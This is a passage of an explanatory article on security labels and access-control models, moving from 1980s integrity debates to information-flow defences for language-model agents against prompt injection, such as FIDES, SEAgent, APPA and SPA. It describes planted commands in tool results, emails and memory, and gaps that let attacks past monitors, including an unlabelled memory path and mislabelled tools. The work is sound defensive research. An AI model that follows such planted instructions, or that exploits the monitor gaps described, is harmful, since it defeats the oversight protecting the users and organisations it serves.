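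The labels restrict what each session may do, but they don't determine which session fits the current context. A trusted program therefore has to start each session and end it when the context changes. If the agent could start any session, it could choose the one with both categories, and the labels would restrict nothing. If the program didn't end sessions, one still running at midnight would keep its permission to send the file after payroll day is over.

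### Assured pipelines

Security researchers had a version of this argument about business records and printers in the 1980s. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) collects several of the main papers.

Boebert and Kain, who were working on a secure computer for Honeywell, wanted it to stamp every printed page with its classification. They called this kind of arrangement an assured pipeline, because data has to pass through a particular program on its way to its destination. The permissions were:

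| Program | Unstamped pages | Stamped pages |
|---|---|---|
| Users' programs | read and write | no access |
| Stamping program | read | read and write |
| Printer driver | no access | read |

They argued that integrity levels couldn't enforce this. If stamped pages have the same level as unstamped pages, or a lower one, a hostile program can remove the stamps. If stamped pages have a higher level, information has to flow upward in integrity, and the programs in the pipeline need exemptions from the rules.

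The result about chains shows that adding categories wouldn't have helped, as long as each program has a single fixed label. A chain leads from unstamped pages to the stamping program, then to stamped pages, and then to the printer driver, but the driver isn't allowed to read unstamped pages.

Boebert and Kain proposed instead that the machine enforce the table directly, a method known as type enforcement. They could then verify two steps of their security proof just by looking at the table: that only the stamping program can write stamped pages, and that the driver can't read unstamped ones. The US National Security Agency later included type enforcement in a version of Linux, according to Linux Journal's *Some Thoughts on the Occasion of the NSA Linux Release*.

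In reply, Lee agreed that integrity levels alone couldn't express these permissions but argued that labels still could. Lee gave each subject two integrity labels, one that governs what it may read and one that limits what it may write. The stamping program could then read unstamped pages and write stamped ones. Lee's labels reproduce the table of permissions but leave out Boebert and Kain's controls on which programs may call which others.

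With two labels for each subject, it is possible to express any table of reads and writes at all. Create a category r_o for each object o and a category w_s for each subject s, and assign labels as follows:

- The label of an object o contains r_o, together with w_s for every subject s that may write to o.
- The write label of a subject s is {w_s}.
- The read label of s contains r_o for every object o that s may read, together with the w categories of all subjects.

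A subject s may write to an object o if o's label includes s's write label. This holds exactly when o's label contains w_s, which is when the table allows the write. Similarly, s may read o if s's read label includes o's label. The w categories never prevent a read, so the result depends only on whether s's read label contains r_o, and it also matches the table.

But this gives up the flow guarantee, which relied on a subject having the same label when it reads and when it writes. Any subject with different read and write labels is to some extent a trusted subject, and somebody has to check its program.

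As part of their proof, Boebert and Kain also had to show that their stamping program chose the correct stamp and put it at the top and bottom of each page. The two designs therefore require trust in much the same program, although in Lee's it is an exception to a general rule.

### Who may run which program on which data?

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney started a related dispute by arguing that businesses worry more about fraud and mistakes than about disclosure. They held that employees should change important records only through certified programs, and that no employee should carry out every step of a purchase, from requesting the goods to authorising the payment. In their model, permission depends on the user, the program and the data. They concluded that a lattice "is not sufficient to characterize integrity policies".

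Shockley, of Gemini Computers, thought systems already on the market could enforce most of these rules. Shockley gave each certified program and each set of records its own categories, and ran each program under labels that covered only the records it needed. Like Lee, Shockley gave subjects separate labels for reading and writing.

The rule about combinations was difficult because a set of categories doesn't record which program goes with which accounts. Suppose that Ana may run the payments program on the supplier accounts and the refunds program on the customer accounts, and that both programs are certified for both sets of accounts. Her clearance has to include the categories for both programs and both sets of accounts, so it also allows her to run the payments program on the customer accounts, which she isn't supposed to do.

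Shockley therefore kept the permitted combinations in a separate protected table. When Ana logs in and selects a program and some accounts, trusted software starts a session only if the table contains that combination. The session then runs under fixed labels. As in the payroll example, trusted software chooses the session and the labels then enforce the policy. Shockley was right that labels can do this, but they don't contain the policy on their own, as Clark and Wilson pointed out.

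After the workshop, Clark and Wilson pointed out that such lists are much harder to set up correctly than a security label on a document. They also noted that separation of duties applies to people, but a computer identifies only accounts. Someone with two accounts may be able to carry out both halves of a transaction, because the computer can't easily detect that the accounts belong to the same person.

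### The Chinese Wall

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised a financial-industry rule meant to prevent conflicts of interest when consultants advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any bank, but after reading one bank's confidential files, may not read another's. The consultant may still work for an oil company, which doesn't compete with banks. Brewer and Nash argued that Bell and LaPadula's model couldn't represent this policy.

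A permanent conflict of interest would be easy to express with fixed labels. In an example from Logrippo, a bank employee's label covers that bank's data and a rival's public data, but not the rival's secrets. The Chinese Wall is harder to express because users can initially choose which bank's files to read. Before Alice has read anything, she may read Bank A's files or Bank B's. After she has read Bank A's, she may not read Bank B's. The subject and object, Alice and Bank B's files, are the same in both contexts, so one fixed label for Alice can't allow the access in the first and forbid it in the second.

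Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, separated Alice from the sessions that work for her. With two banks, A and B, and two oil companies, X and Y, the lattice has ten labels:

- one label for public information
- four labels for a single company: A, B, X and Y
- four labels for a bank and an oil company together: AX, AY, BX and BY
- one label at the top, which dominates all the others and which no consultant may have

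The join of A and B is the top label, so no consultant's session can read the files of both banks. If Alice has chosen Bank A and Oil Company X, each of her sessions can be labelled public, A, X or AX, and that label is fixed. Alice also has a high-water mark, which rises as she chooses clients but can't reach the top label. The system uses this mark to decide which sessions she may start.

Brewer and Nash's conclusion holds if Alice herself must have a fixed label, but not if only her sessions need fixed labels and the system can record her earlier choices. Sandhu's lattice can stop a Trojan horse in one session from passing Bank A's secrets to Bank B, though Alice could still tell Bank B about them in person.

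Nobody uses the top label, which is there to complete the lattice. *On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies* (Denning, 1976) gives a general method for turning other flow policies into lattices while keeping all their valid flows. Logrippo objects to such extra labels because, if a company forbids two analysis centres from sharing their results, a label for someone who knows both seems to contradict the policy. But a label that no subject has doesn't let anyone read anything, so it is dangerous only if an administrator assigns it to somebody.

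### When does one system simulate another?

Whether labels can express a policy also depends on what they have to reproduce. A simulation is a formal demonstration that one access-control system can replace another. *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations* (Garrison and Lee, 2015) found that researchers had defined simulation so differently that some of their results appeared to contradict one another.

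Some early definitions were very permissive. Sandhu and several co-authors required only that the new system be able to grant a permission if and only if the old one could, not that the two systems grant it at the same times. By that standard, even a single fixed label that always lets the agent send the salary file reproduces the payroll rule, because the office's policy also lets the agent send it on payroll day when the HR manager has asked.

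Ammann, Lipton and Sandhu used a much stricter definition, under which the new system must keep the old system's sets unchanged. The payroll sessions fail this test if the sets include the subjects, because one agent has become four.

Tripunitara and Li proposed a definition, the state-matching reduction, that fits the office's problem better. As Garrison and Lee describe it, each question about the old system must correspond to one question about the new system, with the same answer in matching states. For every state that either system can reach, the other must also be able to reach a matching state. Tripunitara and Li proved that such a reduction preserves the answers to questions about what could happen later, such as whether an agent that has read a web page could ever send the salary file.

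The answer to "May the agent send the salary file now?" changes from day to day, but fixed labels alone always give the same answer. The payroll sessions can pass the test only if the system's state includes which session is running. The question then becomes "May the current session write to the payroll channel?" The trusted program that starts and stops sessions also becomes part of the system. If it leaves the payroll session running overnight, the system reaches a state that matches nothing in the office's policy. Comparing each session's permissions separately would miss this, much as checking one state at a time failed to catch System Z.

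Hinrichs and colleagues offered a more flexible set of tests, with optional restrictions for different uses. One restriction stops a simulation from hiding information in names, such as usernames. Under that restriction, a session called "agent-payday-asked" would be suspect if the system had to read the context from its name.

Garrison and Lee added the practical requirement that a simulation give an administrator a definite procedure to follow. Some published simulations change the policy in different ways depending on which questions somebody will ask later. That may be enough to prove a theorem, but an administrator can't know those questions in advance. Agent sessions have the same problem. An agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs to read a web page or send a file, after the trusted program has chosen its label.

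## How well have labels worked on language-model agents?

Most systems that researchers have built for language-model agents label the data instead of choosing the agent's label before the task begins. The agent's label then depends on what the agent reads, as it does under a high-water mark. In this approach, called information-flow control, anything a program derives from a piece of data keeps that data's label.

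Language models make it hard to say what derives from what. In an ordinary program, an analyst can trace a value from one variable to the next and often show that an output depends on only some of the inputs. In a language model, any word in the context window can affect any word of the answer, and no reliable method shows which ones did. The cautious rule is to give the answer the combined label of everything in the window. If the window holds messages m₁ to mₙ, with confidentiality labels λ and integrity levels ω, then

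λ(answer) = λ(m₁) ⊕ … ⊕ λ(mₙ)

ω(answer) = min(ω(m₁), …, ω(mₙ)).

Once the agent has read an email from a stranger, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including tool calls unrelated to the email.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a label, like a water mark, can change only a limited number of times. Each label consists of a trust level and the set of people who may read the data. If there are only two trust levels, reading a single web page can use up the only possible drop in trust. The paper also proves that if the monitor refuses a call because the context isn't trusted enough or a recipient may not read the data, no further reading can make the call acceptable.

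Some researchers have tried to loosen the cautious rule. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer then needs only the labels of those messages. RTBAS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, uses the model's attention weights or a second model's judgement to decide which labels to pass on, so a mistake there produces a wrong label. The systems described below keep the cautious rule, and several try to keep restricted data out of the model's context window.

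### Hiding data from the model

In 2025, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES. Functions wrapped around the tools attach labels to the results and can label each field separately, so an email's date may be trusted while its body isn't. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If the agent summarizes two documents, only people on both documents' lists may read the summary. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out trusted and public.

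Before a tool runs, FIDES can check the call against two policies:

- Trusted action: the model must have decided on the call in a trusted context.
- Permitted flow: everyone who will receive the data must have permission to read it.

In the tests, a bank transfer or password change had to satisfy the first policy, while most tools that send messages had to satisfy only one of the two. Under these policies, the office agent could send the salary file to a payroll firm that isn't on the file's list of readers, as long as nothing untrusted had entered the context. A trusted context counts as a sign that the user wants the file sent. This is similar to the office's condition that the HR manager has asked, but not identical. The call is still allowed if the model misreads a harmless request and sends the file by mistake, and the policies don't check the date.

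Without a way to keep the context trusted, the agent would lose its permission to act as soon as it opened a web page. FIDES therefore compares each tool result with the current label of the context. If adding the result would make the label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, only the variable's name. The planner can use that name in a later call, and the software substitutes the real text just before the tool runs. The office agent could fetch a weather report, forward it to a colleague without reading it, and then run the payroll. Under the strict integrity rules, by contrast, no single agent could both browse the web and send the salary file.

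The planner can't read the hidden text to summarise it, so FIDES borrows the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the text and writes a summary, which FIDES stores in another variable. A command planted in the text can still spoil the summary, but it can't make the second model call a tool, and the planner never reads the summary.

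CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the work in the same way. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), its planner turns the user's request into code, and the isolated model interprets untrusted results while the code runs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about those records. CaMeL's planner can't revise its plan after seeing a result. FIDES is more flexible because its planner may open a variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

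Some tasks require the planner to learn a little about the hidden data. For example, a user might ask the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one. The planner has to know whether such an email exists. It can ask the isolated model, and the software can restrict the answer to "yes" or "no". FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer to influence an action but block an untrusted paragraph from doing so.

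A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain a command. But whoever wrote the email can still influence the answer, and so can get a meeting added to the calendar. Ten such answers together can distinguish 1,024 cases, so if an office relies on this method, it would help to limit the number of questions as well as the type of each answer.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that any series of tool calls the agent makes would have the same publicly visible results if it were run on data that differed only in its secrets. This guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of calls, because the definition holds the series of calls fixed. For example, if the agent books a meeting with Cleo only when her salary is above £50,000, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about her salary. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference,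 a stricter standard, because it would essentially ban every call with public effects once the agent had made a call that might read secrets.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a set of 97 simulated user tasks and 36 attacker goals for testing agents in four settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. To test security, Costa and colleagues combined each user task with every attacker goal from the same setting and planted the attacker's text in the data that the tools return. They averaged their results over five runs.

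With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. A probabilistic defence, in which the model starts by discarding the tools it doesn't expect to need, let through 20. FIDES let through 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them switched on. A plain agent with labels and policy checks, but no hidden variables, also let through none. The security therefore comes from the checks, while the variables are meant to help the agent complete more tasks.

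The counts come from a manual review, which removed cases such as calls that the monitor had blocked but AgentDojo had recorded as successful attacks. The review also excluded attacks that change only what the agent tells the user, such as planted praise for a place to visit, which FIDES isn't designed to prevent.

The cost shows up in the tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them. These are 2025 results, from models that OpenAI has since replaced, with equal weight for each of the four settings:

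| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy checks, no hiding | 84% | 84% |
| Policy checks, no hiding | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 61% |

Labels halved the work a plain agent could do, and hiding data recovered part of the loss. The o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, recovered twice as much as GPT-4o because it was better with variables.

Results varied widely around the averages. On the Slack tasks, policy checks cut the plain GPT-4o agent's success rate from 93% to 20%, and FIDES raised it to 48%. On the travel tasks, the plain agent with checks succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 41% for FIDES. Many travel tasks needed only tools that the policy allowed in an untrusted context, so FIDES had little lost success to recover, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

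Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Labeling the file untrusted is supposed to prevent that, so these refusals are correct under the policy even though the user wanted the work done. Other failures were caused by the model's mistakes. In one, the agent requested a list of Slack channels it didn't need, and the list made its context untrusted.

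In one successful run, the user asked for a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, and the model never looked at them. It judged a transaction suspicious by its size and changed the password. The policy allowed the call because the context was still trusted. The labels could be used to rule out a planted command as the cause, but not to check whether the model had a good reason for the change.

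The test was limited in two ways. Costa and colleagues tested a version of FIDES without the typed answers. AgentDojo also doesn't come with labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which made the labels match the attacks exactly. The zero shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often an office's own labels would be right.

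### Fixing the labels on tools

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, kept their labels fixed. Their system, SEAgent, labels tools, agents and databases once, before the work starts, instead of labelling each piece of data:

| Attribute | Possible values | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Object | local, external, physical | tools |
| Action | read, write, execute | tools |
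| Sensitivity | low, moderate, high | tools |
| Integrity | trusted, unfiltered | tools, agents, databases |
| Privacy | general, personal | tools, databases |

While the agent works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has gone. It adds an arrow from the agent to a tool when the agent calls the tool, an arrow back when the tool returns a result, and an arrow between two agents when one messages the other. Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of rules. Each rule describes a path and the attributes of the things along it, and specifies whether SEAgent should allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

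The main rule against prompt injection refuses a call if two conditions hold:

- The path starts at an external tool with unfiltered output.
- The path ends at a tool that writes or executes something and has moderate or high sensitivity.

If the office agent looks up the weather on the web and then tries to transfer money, the rule blocks the transfer. The labels never change, but the decision depends on what the agent did earlier, because the graph records those actions.

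Another rule blocks any path from a tool that reads highly sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email. If the office emails its payroll, this rule blocks the email every day of the year. Rules can also test the details of a call, so an administrator could make an exception for the payroll firm's address. But rules can't refer to the date or to who made the request.

After each request, SEAgent empties both the graph and the context window. A separate model then picks out earlier messages and results that the next request seems to need, and the software puts them back into the window along with arrows from their original sources. This meets the condition for safely lowering an agent's label, which is that the agent forgets what it has read. If the separate model picks badly, the agent may lack information it needs, but any untrusted result put back into the window still restricts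 what the agent can do.

On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. Against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool in its own compartment, 0.8% succeeded. On InjecAgent, another collection of attacks, 80% succeeded in the undefended agent's worst category, while none succeeded against SEAgent.

Ji and colleagues didn't report how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completed, so its zero can't be set against a cost in the way that the results for FIDES can. Their figures for ordinary work come from API-Bank, a different benchmark, and give the share of tool calls that matched the reference answer:

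| Tools needed for the task | Undefended agent | SEAgent | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 37.3% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 37.3% |

SEAgent did better than the undefended agent in two rows and worse in one, which doesn't suggest a large loss in performance. In a separate test with its memory switched on, it averaged 68.3% against 73.0%. Ji and colleagues also tested teams of agents, and SEAgent met slightly more of the users' goals in one setting and clearly more in another. But they left out the labels and the enforcement in those tests, so the results don't show how much labels reduce performance.

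SEAgent raised only two false alarms on API-Bank. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these alarms, but because anybody can edit Wikipedia, it would also let text planted there reach the tools the rule protects.

A language model proposes the labels, and people check them. To see how much checking this takes, Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and human annotators label the same 80 tools independently. They measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa,

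κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of labels on which the two agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The overall figure was 0.95, but for sensitivity it was only 0.77. The model gave a tool that opens web addresses low sensitivity, for example, while the humans gave it moderate sensitivity because it can lead people to phishing sites.

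Labeling a tool's sensitivity too low can exempt the tool from SEAgent's rule against prompt injection without anybody noticing. The rule doesn't apply to tools with low sensitivity, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers.

### Planning around the labels

The comparison with an unguarded agent makes labels look expensive. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argued that it is the wrong comparison. In practice, many agents ask a person to approve each consequential action, so a fair test should also measure how often labels make the question unnecessary. If vᵢ is the number of calls in task i that would need approval, and there are n tasks, their main measure is

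TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without any human help.

They also built Prudentia, which adds three things to FIDES. The planner sees the labels and the policy for each tool. Before it opens a variable, it has to write a plan that gives the reasons for opening it and the calls that will follow. It can also ask the user to endorse the hidden text instead of approving each later call. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, whereas FIDES would need ten approvals after the planner has read it.

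On AgentDojo, the agents completed these shares of the tasks without human help:

| Model | Approval for every consequential action | Labels, no hiding | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

Labels reduce the need for human intervention. Even with the simplest version, every model did more on its own than under a rule requiring a person to approve every important action. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed 7.3 interventions across all completed tasks, compared with 41.3 for FIDES, and the two systems completed about the same share of tasks when help was unlimited (80.0% for Prudentia and 78.9% for FIDES).

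Prudentia enforces the same policies as FIDES, so most of the gain comes from a planner that wastes fewer of its permissions. This kind of planning requires a capable model. GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES and needed more interventions. It also cost more, at 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task with Prudentia, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES and about one cent or less with labels but no hiding.

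No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would give it. They acknowledge that people who see too many requests start to approve them without thinking, which is a good reason to ask less often. But a single endorsement has greater consequences than a single approval. If the user overlooks a planted command in the email with the ten jobs, the planner reads the command in a context that still counts as trusted, and later trust checks will pass.

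### Confining the damage

In APPA, a system built by Kravchenko and colleagues, a monitor that blocks a call also gives the agent a list of steps that could make the call acceptable. The agent might first have to complete another step of the workflow, get a ruling on that one call from an authorised person or program, or pass the data through an approved program that removes names. It can also do the risky reading in a child branch.

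A child branch is a temporary copy of the agent, with the same conversation and the same label as its parent. Suppose that an agent has to file a complaint that arrived through a public website:

1. Before the child starts, the parent fixes the form of the answer, such as a ticket number and one of three levels of urgency.
2. The child reads the complaint, and its own label becomes untrusted.
3. The software checks that the child's answer has the agreed form, which can't include free text.
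4. The parent receives the answer, and the software discards the child's conversation.

The parent never reads the complaint, so the complaint doesn't force the parent's label to change. This resembles the typed answers in FIDES and has the same weakness, since a planted command can still make the child report the wrong urgency. Kravchenko and colleagues say that the check covers the answer's form, not its truth. The answer stays untrusted unless the system's operator decides otherwise.

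In tests with three 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash), no attacks on APPA succeeded in 1,320 runs. APPA completed 64% to 77% of the tasks in AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark, and 87% to 91% in Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long office scenarios designed to stress-test recovery. Two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46% on Bench-Corp and let attacks through in 26% to 35% of runs.

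That gap is weak evidence about FIDES as a design, because many of the Bench-Corp scenarios depend on conditions that Kravchenko and colleagues didn't include in their FIDES policies, such as an exact recipient, a required order of steps or a message that the agent may send only once. Their tests of APPA with parts removed are better evidence. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full version of APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without child branches and 35% without the suggested remedies. The reduced versions still had no successful attacks. As with FIDES, the refusals blocked the attacks, and the child branches and remedies helped the agent finish its work.

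The FIDES configurations used features documented in Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can therefore use labels and hidden variables without building the system themselves, though this isn't evidence of how many do.

### Checking the whole plan first

Unlike APPA, Girrens and Wang's SPA allows no recovery. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a language with only six kinds of step, including conditions and loops. A checker then works out the label of every value in the plan. If any tool call breaks a policy, the checker rejects the whole plan and the planner can't try again. Checking the whole plan first avoids the half-finished tasks that can result when a monitor allows four calls and refuses the fifth. In a message to the user, SPA blanks out only the items that break the policy.

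The checker also tracks what influences the agent's choice of calls, which explicit secrecy leaves out. If a plan books a hotel only when its online rating is above 4, the booking takes on the rating's label. If the rating came from an untrusted page and the booking tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan.

With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, the results were:

| | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
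|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no labels | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Plan first, with labels | 29.0% | 0.0% |

The labels prevented four attacks in 949 runs and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so on these figures the added security does not seem worth the lost tasks.

The attacks in AgentDojo mostly try to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for, but SPA's labels also guard against tampering with the details of an action the user did ask for. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent saves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user tells it to pay, but an attacker has put a different bank account on the invoice. SPA keeps the invoice's label overnight and refuses to use an untrusted account number in a payment. The payment policy in the FIDES tests checked only whether the decision to pay came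 from a trusted context, not the labels of the payment details. SPA's stricter check causes some of its heavier losses, since legitimate invoices also come from outside.

Girrens and Wang also split the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of several requests, to test whether the agent could use earlier results without showing them to the planner. With labels on, later plans retrieved the stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed, but labels again reduced the share of completed tasks, from 62.5% to 35.3%.

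Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because the newest models resist its planted commands without any defence. An undefended model can therefore score zero successful attacks, just as FIDES did, but that result shows only how the model responds to one set of texts. Kolluri and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who adapted their attacks to the defence and got past one combination of trained defences every time, and past twelve other probabilistic defences with similar ease. The zero for FIDES follows from rules that apply whatever the model does, as long as certain assumptions hold.

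### What the guarantees depend on

Even an attacker who fully controls a model can't get it to make a call that the policy forbids, provided that the labels are correct, the tools do what their descriptions say, and every relevant action passes through the monitor. The model can still make any call that the policy allows, including a foolish one. Kolluri and colleagues therefore say that labels can replace human approval as a protection against attacks, but not against a model's own mistakes.

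Correct labels are hard to obtain for ordinary office data. Costa and colleagues inferred the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients, though someone may have shared it more widely since. They also mention that a system could raise a document's integrity label after a program that detects planted commands has approved it. Such programs make mistakes, so the monitor could enforce its rules correctly and still trust a document that contains planted commands.

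A tool whose description is deliberately or accidentally wrong can also defeat the labels. Bench-Corp includes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checks only the context's current label allows the call because the agent hasn't read anything confidential yet, and the label changes only after the email is sent. APPA prevents this by adding the tool's declared label before the call runs. It also checks the actual result afterwards, which protects the context if the declaration was wrong but can't undo an email that has already been sent.

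FIDES and SEAgent assume that tools are trustworthy. SPA has an optional mode for cases where tool descriptions may be untrustworthy. In that mode, the planner works from imagined tools based on the user's request, and the software looks for matching real tools once the plan is finished. The software failed to find a match in about three-quarters of the runs, and the agent completed 6.7% of the tasks with labels on.

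The remaining assumption is that the check always runs, which is an old requirement for reference monitors. In one of the FIDES configurations that Kravchenko and colleagues tested, the policy didn't cover the path from the agent's stored memory to its answers to the user. The agent did very well on tasks that used this path. But when the researchers also used prompts that encouraged the models to follow planted instructions, 103 of 150 attacks on the memory succeeded.

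Where a company installs the monitor also limits what the monitor can do. A gateway between the agent and its tools can refuse calls and inspect results, but using child branches requires control over the software that fills the context window. A company may not have that control if it rents the agent from another provider.

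## Can a label represent the probability that an agent complies?

When the policy allows a call, the office relies on the agent to follow its instructions. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and which the agent can violate, such as "don't send the salary file unless the HR manager has asked for it". The compliance probability C(s, n) is the chance that agent s follows norm n in a given situation. If a label could hold this probability, an office could give its more reliable agents more access.

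Barton Nicholls, of the networking company Cohesive Networks, has argued that no label can represent the probability that an agent complies. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited public comments on the security of AI agents (docket NIST-2025-0035). Nicholls replied in March with *Technical Companion* (Nicholls, 2026), which presents a theory of "Intrinsic Access Control", Nicholls's term for an agent obeying an instruction that nothing outside the agent enforces. *InAC Security (NIST RFI)* (Nicholls, 2026), on the project's website, describes it as an "unnamed sixth" model of access control, alongside mandatory control and four others.

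The submission is self-published and names Anthropic's Claude as a co-submitter. Its compliance rates are estimates. Nicholls had designed a benchmark to measure them but hadn't run it, and says so. The estimates are also inconsistent. Agents under attack resist 40–65% of the time in one passage and 40–80% in another.

### Nicholls's argument

Nicholls defines the model as a tuple, (S, O, N, A, C, Auth, R, Ω).

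- S and O are the agents and the objects, as in the label model.
- N is a set of norms in ordinary language.
- A gives each agent a number from 0 to 1 for its alignment, meaning how likely it is to interpret instructions correctly and comply with them.
- C gives each pair of an agent and a norm a compliance probability.
- Auth ranks the sources of norms, with the system's designer above its operator and the operator above other agents.
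- R is a set of roles, such as observer or autonomous worker, and Ω assigns each agent a role at each time.

When an agent considers an action, the outcome is random, and Nicholls gives its probability as

Pr[allow] = ∏ (1 − C(s, n)) × ∏ C(s, n),

where the first product runs over the norms that prohibit the action and the second over the norms that permit it. If a single norm forbids sending the salary file and the agent's compliance is 0.97, then Pr[allow] = 0.03.

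The formula gives odd results in other cases too. If two norms permit an action, each with compliance 0.97, the probability is 0.94, so a second permission makes the action less likely. If no norm applies, both products are empty and the probability is 1, which implies that agents are certain to take any action that no norm covers.

Nicholls argues that mandatory access control can't reproduce this model, for three reasons. First, a rigid label can't encode compliance, which is probabilistic and varies with context. Second, dominance is a total ordering of security levels, while compliance is a real number. Third, the operating system enforces labels from outside, but an agent enforces norms on itself.

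### Numbers as labels

Dominance isn't a total order, because neither the label of the salary file nor that of the list of first-aiders dominates the other. Treating it as a total order doesn't support the argument anyway, because numbers between 0 and 1 are totally ordered and would fit most easily into a model that required such an order.

In fact they fit into the ordinary model too. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a lattice in which the join of two numbers is the larger and the meet is the smaller. An administrator could set λ(s) to the agent's estimated compliance and λ(o) to the lowest compliance that the office will accept for that object, and allow access when

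λ(s) ≥ λ(o).

This is the usual secrecy rule for reading and Biba's integrity rule for writing, with reliability in place of integrity. When there are several norms, the label is a list of numbers, which the monitor compares one by one. In an invented example from Nicholls, an agent that approves benefit claims has a compliance of 0.97 with a norm about human oversight and 0.85 with a norm about verifying what other agents tell it. Its label (0.97, 0.85) dominates (0.90, 0.80), but neither it nor (0.90, 0.95) dominates the other, so the lists are only partially ordered, like levels with categories.

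So a label can hold a probability. The trouble starts when the probability changes. Nicholls estimates that the same agent's compliance with the oversight norm drops from 0.97 to 0.60 under attack. Suppose an office requires at least 0.9:

| Situation | Estimated compliance | What the office wants | Label fixed at 0.97 | Label fixed at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | allow | allow | refuse |
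| Under attack | 0.60 | refuse | allow | refuse |

Each label is right in only one situation, and averaging them doesn't help. If attacks make up a share p of all situations, the average is 0.97 − 0.37p, which stays above 0.9 until p reaches about 19%. Below that share, the office would allow access during every attack, and an attacker can choose to attack when it matters most.

Nicholls is therefore right that a fixed label can't represent C as it varies. But Nicholls's own definition has the same defect. C takes only an agent and a norm and returns one number, so it can't return 0.97 in one situation and 0.60 in another.

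The label could instead fall from 0.97 to 0.60 when the agent reads something untrusted, as an integrity label does under a low-water mark. This would give the right answers in the table, as long as attacks arrive only through untrusted material. Labels called High and Low would give the same answers if only High could pass, because dominance uses only the order of the labels. The monitor would therefore be ranking agents by reliability, and the size of the gap between 0.97 and 0.60 would not affect its decisions.

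Labels also combine differently from probabilities. Suppose a payment passes through two agents, each labeled with its 0.9 probability of complying. The meet of their labels is 0.9, because the meet of any label with itself is that same label. But the probability that both agents comply is 0.81 if their failures are independent. The lattice's meet operation therefore gives the reliability of the least reliable agent in a chain, not the reliability of the whole chain.

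### What the independence proof proves

Nicholls's main theorem is that Intrinsic Access Control can't be reduced to any combination of the older models. In those models, something outside the subject enforces the rules, whereas in Nicholls's model the agent restrains itself, so the enforcer and the subject are the same. The proof is that no combination of models with separate enforcers can produce a model in which the enforcer is the subject.

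This establishes a difference in who enforces the policy, but not whether labels can express it. An office could put every file's label and the rule against reading up in an agent's instructions. The system would then count as Intrinsic Access Control because the agent enforces a label policy on itself, but its permissions would be exactly those of the label model. Conversely, a monitor with a clock can enforce a norm like "send the file only on payroll day."

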